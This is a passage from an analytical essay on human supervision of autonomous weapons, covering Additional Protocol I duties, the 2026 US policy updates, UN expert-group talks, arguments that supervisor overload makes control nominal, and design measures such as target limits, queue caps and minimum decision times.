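Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not limit this duty to the commander, so it also applies to a supervisor who can stop a weapon. In the drone mission, a supervisor who sees that one of the vehicles is an ambulance must call the drone off. The duty does not prohibit weapons that nobody can recall, such as shells, but whoever fires one must complete the checks beforehand.

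The law does not require a separate approval for each target. The people responsible must still be able to distinguish civilian from military objects throughout the attack, and they may not treat separate military objectives in a town as a single objective when bombarding it. Before sending the drones, the commander would have to ask what else in the square the software might classify as an armoured vehicle.

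The protocol adds that if there is doubt about whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not. This presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt, and a reviewer may have none if a database lists a school as a military facility, as US databases reportedly did at Minab. The duty to verify is then the stronger protection, because it applies even when the reviewer has no doubt.

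### The overdue update to the US directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

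The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. That definition could cover both a weapon that acts unless someone stops it and one that waits for approval.

The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. No updated text was publicly available by early December, so the 2023 wording on human judgment remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April.

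A week after the memorandum, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter warning that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The senator asked how the new version would prevent such accidents, including those that begin with a recommendation from decision-support software. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases.

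Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, there would be no record of how often a system's supervisors missed an error.

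The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### AI-initiated action in US doctrine and the British debate

A new chapter in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

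The same doctrine says that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix warns that automation cannot replace human thinking. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not by itself authorise any weapon. The doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. This would help only if the platforms had observed the target separately.

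Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials may similarly lift requirements that people always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. The official's argument has some force where a delay would lose a battle, but errors are no less harmful because an enemy is indifferent to them.

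British policy documents already allow different forms of human control. The Cove quotes one that requires "appropriate human oversight" and another that describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase plainly requires a person to select every target, so the government might be able to change its practice without changing the wording. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

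### The United Nations expert group

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 they gave an expert group three years to agree on what an international instrument might contain. The mandate, which United Nations (2025) reproduces, left open whether that instrument would be binding.

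The meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was difficult to settle, and Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group's account of the September 2025 session, describes technical debates about it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from that December, provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Under that wording, software that only recommends targets would fall outside the rules.

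The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the agreed elements a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic transcript, they include:

- a description of the weapons concerned
- an affirmation that the law of armed conflict applies, with related prohibitions
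- a requirement for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, with details of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risk during a weapon's development and use, on the basis that people can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft included a ban on using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for adequate reliability in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Some of this may have changed before September. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the final text lacked important paragraphs.

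The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes further than the July draft. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. The drone mission would satisfy this restriction if the software could reliably recognise armoured vehicles.

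Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law is sufficient and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important, but said that each state should decide what form it takes. The United States and Israel also opposed the plan to negotiate binding rules, according to a Reuters report that Khaama Press relayed. Around 100 countries supported such rules, but the convention requires consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

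The Review Conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one immediately. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the mandate watered down and blamed Russia and the United States.

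### Limits on load, review time and errors

The standards refer to the supervisor's workload, the time for each check and the detection of errors only in general terms:

| Text | On workload and time | On catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's elements | Judgment and intervention must be timely | The user needs accurate information |
| Sharkey's conditions | "Sufficient time for deliberation" | The person must be able to notice changes in the target |
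| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | A supervised weapon must let operators stop it before damage is unacceptable | Testing must be realistic, and displays understandable |
| Additional Protocol I | Whatever is feasible in the circumstances | Attackers must verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks |
| NSPM-11 | None | People must be able to monitor the system and correct it |
| July 2026 UN draft, as the ICRC describes it | None | The weapon must be adequately reliable |

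Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figures either. None of the published standards sets a maximum number of items per supervisor, a minimum review time or a share of errors that people must catch. Neither Bloomberg's account of the US targeting doctrine nor den Bosch's summary of the final UN elements mentions such a limit. A force could therefore claim to meet most of these standards without measuring how well its supervisors perform.

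The convention does set numerical limits for some other weapons. Under its 1996 rules on mines, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A similar limit for supervisors would be harder to write, because a factory can test thousands of identical fuses, while the share of errors a person catches changes with the length of the watch, the clarity of the evidence and the rarity of errors. A rule that required supervisors to catch 90 per cent of errors would have to specify the test conditions and the share of sound recommendations they could reject.

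## Does overload make human control nominal?

Without a limit on how many decisions a supervisor may face, a force can truthfully say that a person oversees its weapons even if that person has no time to check anything. Some critics conclude that human control of fast weapons is nominal, meaning that someone has the title of supervisor but cannot change what the weapon does. Their argument runs as follows:

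1. A supervisor controls an engagement (an attack on one target) only if able to recognise and stop a wrong one.
2. That ability needs time, independent evidence and attention.
3. Some systems produce engagements faster than a supervisor can supply these.
4. In those cases, the supervisor does not control individual engagements.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey make the strongest versions of this argument. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on the people who supervise weapons that use AI.

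The cognitive limit arises because people working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic judgment and to treat the machine as the expert. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might correct this, but developers keep updating the software, so a supervisor's understanding of it may go out of date.

The epistemic limit concerns what the supervisor can know. Schwarz gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow in the background. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to produce this fault, so the example is not evidence of how common such faults are. But it shows that a system can give right answers for a reason that will fail elsewhere, while its supervisor sees only the answers.

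The temporal limit on human control is the machine's speed. Schwarz quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off.

Sharkey also relies on the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking. He has argued that when several aircraft choose targets at once, people will be unable to make all the decisions to kill. But in *Staying in the loop* (2016), he also argues that balancing human and computer abilities well would protect people better than leaving control to computers. For him, overload is a reason to rule out some weapons. Schwarz goes further and doubts that people can keep enough control over AI-enabled weapons to make morally meaningful decisions, although she thinks the legal concept of meaningful human control is a useful safeguard. Her doubt is much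 broader than the numbered argument, which applies only to systems that outpace their supervisors.

### Control before the engagement

An artillery crew controls its fire even though it cannot recall a shell. People can also control an autonomous weapon before it attacks, by choosing the weapon, the place, the duration and the type of target. Control therefore does not seem to require the ability to stop a mistaken attack.

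In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that this earlier control is better. He accepts most of the argument about overload and cites Schwarz in support of it. In his view, a person supervising a weapon in combat will nearly always have to think quickly and intuitively, whereas the people who program and activate it beforehand have time to deliberate. He would replace real-time control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer Mary Cummings. Under this approach, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

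Heller says that controlling the targets of a whole swarm will be cognitively impossible. In the OFFSET exercises, a commander directed more than 100 vehicles through group orders, without judging each target, so the exercises don't contradict Heller's claim.

Heller's objection shows that the first premise fails as a general definition of control, since a commander can control an attack without being able to stop any part of it. But control in advance works only under conditions the commander foresaw. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, points out that a combatant may surrender, civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated.

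The longer a weapon searches, the more likely civilians are to enter the area before it strikes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that civilians will enter an empty area. The chance that they have entered is 1 per cent when a shell lands after one minute, but 45 per cent when a drone has searched for an hour.

A Russian drone that killed three civilians in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026 shows that choosing where a weapon goes may give people little control over what it hits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026), people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, but its own software probably chose the final target. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper that the drone had no antenna for a human pilot. If so, nobody could have called it off after launch. The people who sent it chose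 the location, but anyone would expect to find civilians at a petrol station.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an earlier Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. People chose the area and AI identified the targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". With a weapon like that, only the choice of area protects civilians. That may be enough in a field that holds only soldiers, as long as nobody else arrives.

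### Checking some engagements, or all of them at once

The second premise, that a supervisor needs time, independent evidence and attention, follows from the five steps of a review. But a supervisor need not spend that time on each item. If a supervisor hears by radio that friendly aircraft are returning, one order to hold fire covers every track on the screen. A 30-second check that applies to 20 tracks takes an average of 1.5 seconds per track. Such an order also stops justified engagements, so it works better when the response can be delayed than when a missile must be stopped immediately.

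Reviewers can also spot some errors without independent evidence. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a person reviewing AI-generated targets can still do a sanity check and catch mistakes that no person would make. The reviewer cannot verify the machine's reasoning, so a plausible mistake will get through.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is also too broad if it means that an overloaded supervisor controls nothing. Suppose six targets arrive each minute and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The supervisor can check two of the six and would lose control of the other four. If the supervisor can tell which two are most doubtful, checking those may catch more than a third of the errors.

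Under control by exception, the weapon attacks the other four targets because the supervisor has not vetoed them, so overload alone can make the veto nominal. Under control by consent, those targets wait for approval, and the supervisor keeps control by refusing to hurry. Overload makes consent nominal only when the supervisor begins to approve targets without checking them, perhaps because a commander demands more strikes.

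### Whether overload is a fixed property of a weapon

One could answer the third premise by redesigning the system. The number of items a supervisor can handle depends on the display, the task and the size of the team, so engineers may be able to remove an overload that exists today. The critics' claim would then be true only of a particular version of a weapon, used in a particular way.

That answer is sound, but a force that says its new display has solved the problem has to show that supervisors catch errors with it at the pace and in the conditions of combat. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for certification before the government awards a contract. This would give the military and Congress shared evidence of where a system can be trusted and where it will probably fail. The certification tests would have to include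 the supervisor as well as the weapon to settle the argument about overload.

Training is a less certain remedy than better equipment. Heller cites a 1993 experiment in which officers trained in anti-air warfare ignored base rates (how common each possibility was) and the reliability of their sources. They also remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

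Critics who claim that human control of a particular weapon is nominal also need measurements of how many items its supervisor receives and how long a check takes. A high number of drones or strikes is not enough to establish either.

### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Heller and his colleague Lena Trabucco argue in *Beyond the Ban* that autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, not by the quality of human control. If machines ever did better, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that people could do the killing. On this view, it matters little that a supervisor cannot stop the weapon if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

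Soldiers make serious mistakes when they are tired, frightened or short of time. Trabucco and Heller describe a case in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where there had been attacks before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and, because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass, mistook the group for men. They killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

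They also report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles that the US lost in the 1991 Gulf War. This share, 77 per cent, is so high partly because the enemy destroyed only eight. We would need to know how many vehicles American gunners fired at to work out how often they misidentified one.

The comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons is fair in principle, and anyone who rejects the weapons because they make mistakes has to address it. But nobody can yet carry it out, and Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that no systematic comparison exists. They propose to list the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measure how well soldiers and machines perform them, estimate how far each could improve, and then identify the situations in which one would do better.

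Their article offers thin evidence for machines. They mention a security system for doorways that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. That figure leaves out how often the system flags unarmed people, and in a crowd where few carry weapons, even a low false-alarm rate could make most of its alarms false. Heller's certification has the same gap, because certifying that a weapon performs at least as well as soldiers requires measuring both first.

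Machines can also fail together. If 100 soldiers and 100 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, both groups average one wrong attack. If the soldiers err independently, the chance of ten or more wrong attacks is less than one in a million. If the drones share software and one fault affects them all, there is a 1 per cent chance of 100 wrong attacks. Comparing average errors would miss this difference, which might reasonably make a commander fear the drones more. Shared software also lets engineers who find a fault correct it in every drone, while each soldier has to be trained separately.

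Schwarz's example of a fast failure is the 2010 "flash crash", which she describes in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's official position. She writes that trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes, and that it took years to establish the cause. A stock market differs from a battle in many ways, and nobody has reported a comparable failure among autonomous weapons. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, however, because few forces have used these weapons in large numbers.

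Heller counts machines' lack of anger and fear as an advantage. Neil Renic and Schwarz reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. These cases show that removing anger from killing is not enough to make it lawful or restrained, though they do not show that machines will behave in the same way, because people organised the violence.

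### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake that tests both sides of this debate. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

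The case supports Heller's point that a person who approves an attack may still get it wrong. No machine was recommending targets faster than Ramos could check them, and he had trained observers, air support and radios. Several sources also agreed, though the snipers and machine gunners may have been more likely to see an enemy because they expected one. If so, their reports were less independent than they seemed.

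Heller's opponents can reply that an autonomous weapon with the same information might have fired at the same place, only sooner. Ramos thinks software might have helped by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that would have been decision support, and he would still have made the decision. His account doesn't show whether a machine would have done better.

Ramos concludes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but should not replace human judgment in close ground combat. People there have to infer intent from context, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. The soldiers who shot the grass cutters made the same kind of inference and got it badly wrong. Human judgment may still be the best available in such places, but Ramos's experience and the Afghan farmers' deaths give little reason to think it is reliable.

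### The cost of delay

Military critics of human review object that any check takes time, and that delay can lead to deaths or let an enemy escape. A writer in The Cipher Brief argues that a force with a person at the point of decision can act only as fast as that person, while an enemy may leave people out. The writer adds that if a reviewer repeats the machine's work, much of the purpose of using a machine is lost, and if not, so is much of the purpose of having a reviewer.

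Suppose human review of 1,000 incoming aircraft prevents seven wrong engagements, but the delay lets 20 attackers through. Whether the review is worth the delay depends on who was in the seven aircraft and what the 20 attackers hit. If the reviewer approves every engagement by reflex, the delay still lets the 20 attackers through, but the review prevents no wrong engagements.

Human approval can be nominal even without AI. The Cipher Brief cites a 2025 ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's work for the Pentagon. Engineers in China maintained government computer systems, and Americans known as "digital escorts" entered the changes for them to comply with rules on foreign access. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

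The article is less convincing on how much speed matters for weapons. Its figures come from computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A force can usually repair a hacked network but cannot undo a strike. The writer accepts that computer security is the easier case and does not call for full autonomy in lethal decisions.

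### Three cases

The strength of the argument about overload, and of the objections to it, depends on the mission. These three missions and their figures are invented:

| | Missile defence of a ship at sea | Drone swarm over a town | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Eight incoming missiles | 180 vehicles in an hour | One suspected command post |
| Time available | 80 seconds for all eight | 30 seconds to veto each attack | Three days |
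| Time for a proper check | 30 seconds each | Two minutes each | Several hours |

On the ship, the supervisor could check two of the eight missiles before they arrived. Requiring approval for each interception would leave the crew exposed to the other six, so the objection about delay is strongest here. Real systems work even faster; two ship defenses, the Phalanx gun and the SeaRAM missile launcher, complete their task within seconds, according to the ICRC blog post. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

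Control over each interception is nominal in this case, but the captain still decides when to switch on automatic mode and what it may fire at. Few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship on the open sea, so the captain might limit the system to objects below 100 metres that are moving faster than 250 metres a second, or about 490 knots. Iran Air Flight 655 was too high and, at about 380 knots, too slow to be fired at under that rule. But the rule would let slower missiles through and would not protect a friendly jet flying low and fast. A captain who found it safe in mid-ocean would also have to reassess it near an air base.

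Thirty drones over the town each find a vehicle that might belong to the enemy every ten minutes. A check takes two minutes, but the supervisor has only 30 seconds, so the supervisor cannot finish even one check. If the drones waited for approval, the supervisor could check 30 of the 180 vehicles found each hour, and the other 150 would wait. The delay would usually mean a missed vehicle, but the harm could be greater if the vehicle was carrying fighters to attack soldiers nearby.

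Control in advance is also weak when the swarm operates over a town. The commander can choose the district and the hour, but cannot foresee which family will load a pickup truck and flee. Trabucco and Heller suggest that a weapon that cannot distinguish reliably should attack only categories of object that are unquestionably targetable. Ordinary pickup trucks would not qualify. Unless the commander narrows the targets or slows the attacks, nobody has effective control over whom the swarm kills, so the numbered argument applies fully here.

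The planned strike allows ample time to check one building. Overload arises only if the commander creates it, for example by ordering strikes on 1,000 buildings. Over the three days, twenty staff working ten hours a day could then spend an average of only 36 minutes of staff time on each building, instead of several hours. The commander could remove the overload by attacking fewer buildings or starting later, which a ship's captain facing eight missiles cannot do.

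The staff still need evidence beyond the database entry that produced the recommendation. They also need to check the target again shortly before they release the weapon, because people may have moved in since the first check. Delay usually matters little when the target is a building, although the commanders inside may leave.

### Blame without control

Suppose the swarm destroys a family's truck. The log will record that the supervisor received a warning 30 seconds before the attack and did not veto it. An investigator who reads only the log may blame the supervisor, although no one could have completed a two-minute check in that time.

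The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The blame is unfair, and it can be dangerous because an organisation that has punished the supervisor may feel no need to correct the design.

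The military cases only partly fit this pattern. Investigators recommended discipline in both the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 and the Vincennes case, but the US military disciplined neither the officer who had directed the Patriot batteries nor anyone from the Vincennes. The greater problem in these cases may have been that nobody was held accountable for the deaths.

Heller replies that gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist with soldiers. He argues that a person who intentionally uses such a weapon to commit a war crime is as responsible as one who uses a rifle. This is a good answer to the claim that no one could ever be guilty, but it does not address the moral crumple zone, where someone is blamed for an error they had no fair chance to prevent.

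The Cipher Brief's writer would place more responsibility on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do. This follows from the case for control in advance. If a commander's real decision was to release the swarm over the town, the commander should answer for it. But when so many people share responsibility, it can be hard to assign to any of them, especially if each relied on another's tests.

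Ramos told his commander at once that the mistaken shooting was his decision and his responsibility. The claim made sense because he had the authority to withhold fire and had weighed the reports himself. The same claim from the swarm's supervisor would be false, though the supervisor might still feel guilty. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on human-machine teams, warns that working so closely with a machine may contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong.

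### The conclusion that survives

The numbered argument succeeds for weapons that act before a supervisor can complete a check, and for those that produce more targets than the supervisor can check in time. Human control over the unchecked engagements is nominal no matter how alert or well trained the supervisor is, even if the supervisor has a veto or the arrangement is called "human on the loop".

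The argument does not show that human control of weapons is impossible in general. The ship's captain can exercise real control in advance because conditions at sea are fairly predictable, and the staff planning a strike on one building have time to check the target. The swarm's commander can recover control by sending fewer drones, restricting their targets or making them wait.

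## Designing weapons around the supervisor's limits

Designers can fit a weapon to the person who supervises it by reducing the number of drones, restricting their targets or making them wait. They can also change what the weapon does when the supervisor responds late, what the supervisor sees and how many people share the work. Each choice has a drawback, usually missed targets, lost time or extra staff, and each can fail without anyone noticing.

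### Limits before activation

A limit that a commander sets in advance prevents some errors altogether, which leaves fewer for the supervisor to catch. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describe the main ones:

- Target type. A weapon that attacks only tanks raises fewer concerns than one that attacks vehicles civilians might also use.
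- Area. The commander can confine the weapon to one place, or fix it to the ground.
- Duration. The longer a weapon operates, the more the situation around it can change.
- Effects. The user should know the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver in an attack.
- Fail-safes. The weapon stops, returns or destroys itself if it malfunctions or goes beyond its area or time.

The effects of reducing a mission's area and duration multiply. A one-hour mission over a square with four-kilometre sides covers 960 square-kilometre-minutes. Halving the sides and cutting the time to 15 minutes reduces that to 60. If civilians enter every part of the area at the same steady rate, the smaller mission will encounter one-sixteenth as many.

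A commander could also limit the number of engagements. Limiting munitions does this only roughly, because a weapon may fire twice at one target. If the software mistakes every tractor for a tank, a drone with permission for three engagements can destroy at most three tractors before it needs further permission.

Several of these limits are established practice. Most existing autonomous weapons can attack only certain types of target, and armed forces use warnings, barriers or exclusion zones to keep civilians away from mines and automatic air defences. The advice on how to combine the limits has a weaker basis. It draws on legal analysis, research on past systems and a two-day workshop where experts worked through fictional missions, and nobody has tested the combinations against one another.

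The drawback of these limits is that the weapon ignores real targets outside them, and an enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. The limits also describe what an object looks like, which may not change when its legal protection does, for example when a tank's crew surrenders. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want people to keep supervising in most cases, but they accept that a supervisor can't keep up when a ship faces many incoming missiles. In that situation, they argue, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings must make up for the weaker supervision.

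Some experimental evidence supports having people set goals while machines work out the details. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had people guide a network of simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The participants chose where to concentrate the search and approved each weapon release, while the software assigned tasks and planned routes. Human guidance improved mission performance by up to 50 per cent, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. The performance gain does not measure how many wrong identifications people caught.

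### When the supervisor does not answer

Under control by consent, a weapon holds fire if the supervisor is late, and under control by exception it goes ahead. The better default depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that p is the chance that an unanswered recommendation is wrong, W is the harm from attacking a wrong target, and M is the harm from letting a real one go. Attacking without an answer then causes an expected harm of p × W, and holding fire causes (1 − p) × M. Holding fire does less harm when:

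p > M/(W + M)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should hold fire whenever more than one in ten unanswered recommendations is wrong. If the two are equally bad, it should hold fire only when more than half are wrong. Missing a building that the force can attack tomorrow does little harm, so holding fire is nearly always better. Missing a missile that is about to hit a crowded ship does very great harm.

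This calculation can guide a designer, but it does not make an attack lawful, and choosing any figure for W means putting a value on the lives of strangers. The inputs are also hard to estimate. Items go unanswered mostly when the supervisor is busy, and the machine may be wrong more often then than on average.

The main danger of holding fire by default is that people start approving everything to keep the weapon working. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people only rubber-stamp a machine's choice, the result may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. A weapon that attacks by default will do so whether its supervisor agrees or is overloaded, injured or cut off by jamming. A delay on the radio link also shortens the time for a veto, so a three-second delay reduces a forty-second review window to thirty-seven seconds.

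A weapon can use both defaults. For example, if the supervisor doesn't answer, it might attack over open sea but hold fire near a shipping lane. The supervisor then has to know at every moment which rule applies. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 began when an officer gave an order and overlooked its effect in automatic mode.

### Caps and minimum decision times

A cap on the queue keeps the machine from sending a supervisor more items than anyone could check in time. If a check takes 30 seconds on average and each item must be reviewed within three minutes, a supervisor can finish six items that arrive together, so the machine should send a seventh to someone else or hold it back. A cap of four would be safer, since some checks take longer than average.

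Caps work better for planned strikes, where the commander controls the pace, than for defence against an attack. They fail if the commander raises the cap whenever the queue is full, or if supervisors clear the queue by approving items without reading them.

To prevent that last problem, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum decision time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would cover attacks on people and platforms such as ships and vehicles. It would exclude defences against munitions already in flight, such as the Trophy system, which protects vehicles from rockets and has only milliseconds to act. Commanders could waive the five seconds when they had to, or require more time where many civilians were present.

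As worded, the rule lets a supervisor approve ten recommendations after five seconds if they appear together, because their waiting periods run at the same time. That leaves an average of half a second for each. The waiting period should instead begin when the supervisor opens an item and apply only to that item. One supervisor could then approve no more than 12 items a minute.

People can wait through a delay without looking. When Wolfe and his colleagues made searchers respond more slowly, the searchers were no better at finding rare targets. A delay gives the supervisor time to check, but something else has to ensure that they do.

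### Whether the evidence supports five seconds

ARI bases its five-second figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. It interprets them as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds but little after that. Five seconds is the middle of this range.

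Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested this kind of awareness directly. They showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. They also reviewed earlier experiments. Together, the results show how much the necessary time depends on what the driver has to do:

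| What the driver has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Look up from another activity | 0.5 seconds on average |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average |
| Check a mirror | About 3 seconds on average |
| Get safely past a hazard | Few managed with 2 seconds' warning; driving was much safer with 5 or 8 |
| Notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as a driver already in control | At least 8 seconds |
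| Remember where the surrounding cars are | Improvement levelled off at 7–12 seconds |
| Judge the speeds of those cars | Still improving at 20 seconds |

Five seconds is enough time to react but not to understand the whole scene. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, which is the top of ARI's range. The trade publication EE World Online reports that drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. With this much variation, a rule based on the average would give slower drivers too little time.

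A supervisor also has to find out whether the machine's label is true, whereas a driver can trust what is visible through the windscreen. If checking the label takes a radio call, the call alone may last longer than five seconds. In a 1988 study that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 per cent. A short look therefore reduces detection most when the signs are faint, as they would be in a plausible machine error.

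ARI also cites combat research in which identification became significantly worse when friendly positions were about ten seconds out of date. It treats ten seconds as the point beyond which waiting does real harm, but the research is about the age of the data and sets no limit on how long a person should spend thinking about it. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) compares electronic identification with blue-force tracking, which shows troops where friendly units are. A vehicle driving at 15 metres a second will be 150 metres from a position reported ten seconds ago, which is a reason to update the display more often.

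ARI says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired, because they had no good independent evidence. ARI itself says the case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the shootdown.

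A five-second minimum is therefore defensible as protection against reflex approval, and it might let a supervisor notice that a supposed attack boat is plainly a ferry. But there is little evidence that people can verify a target in that time, and a force that complies with the rule may cite it as proof of human judgment. A better minimum would be based on how long trained supervisors take to complete a proper check on that particular weapon, with enough time for the slow ones.

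### Filtering and ranking

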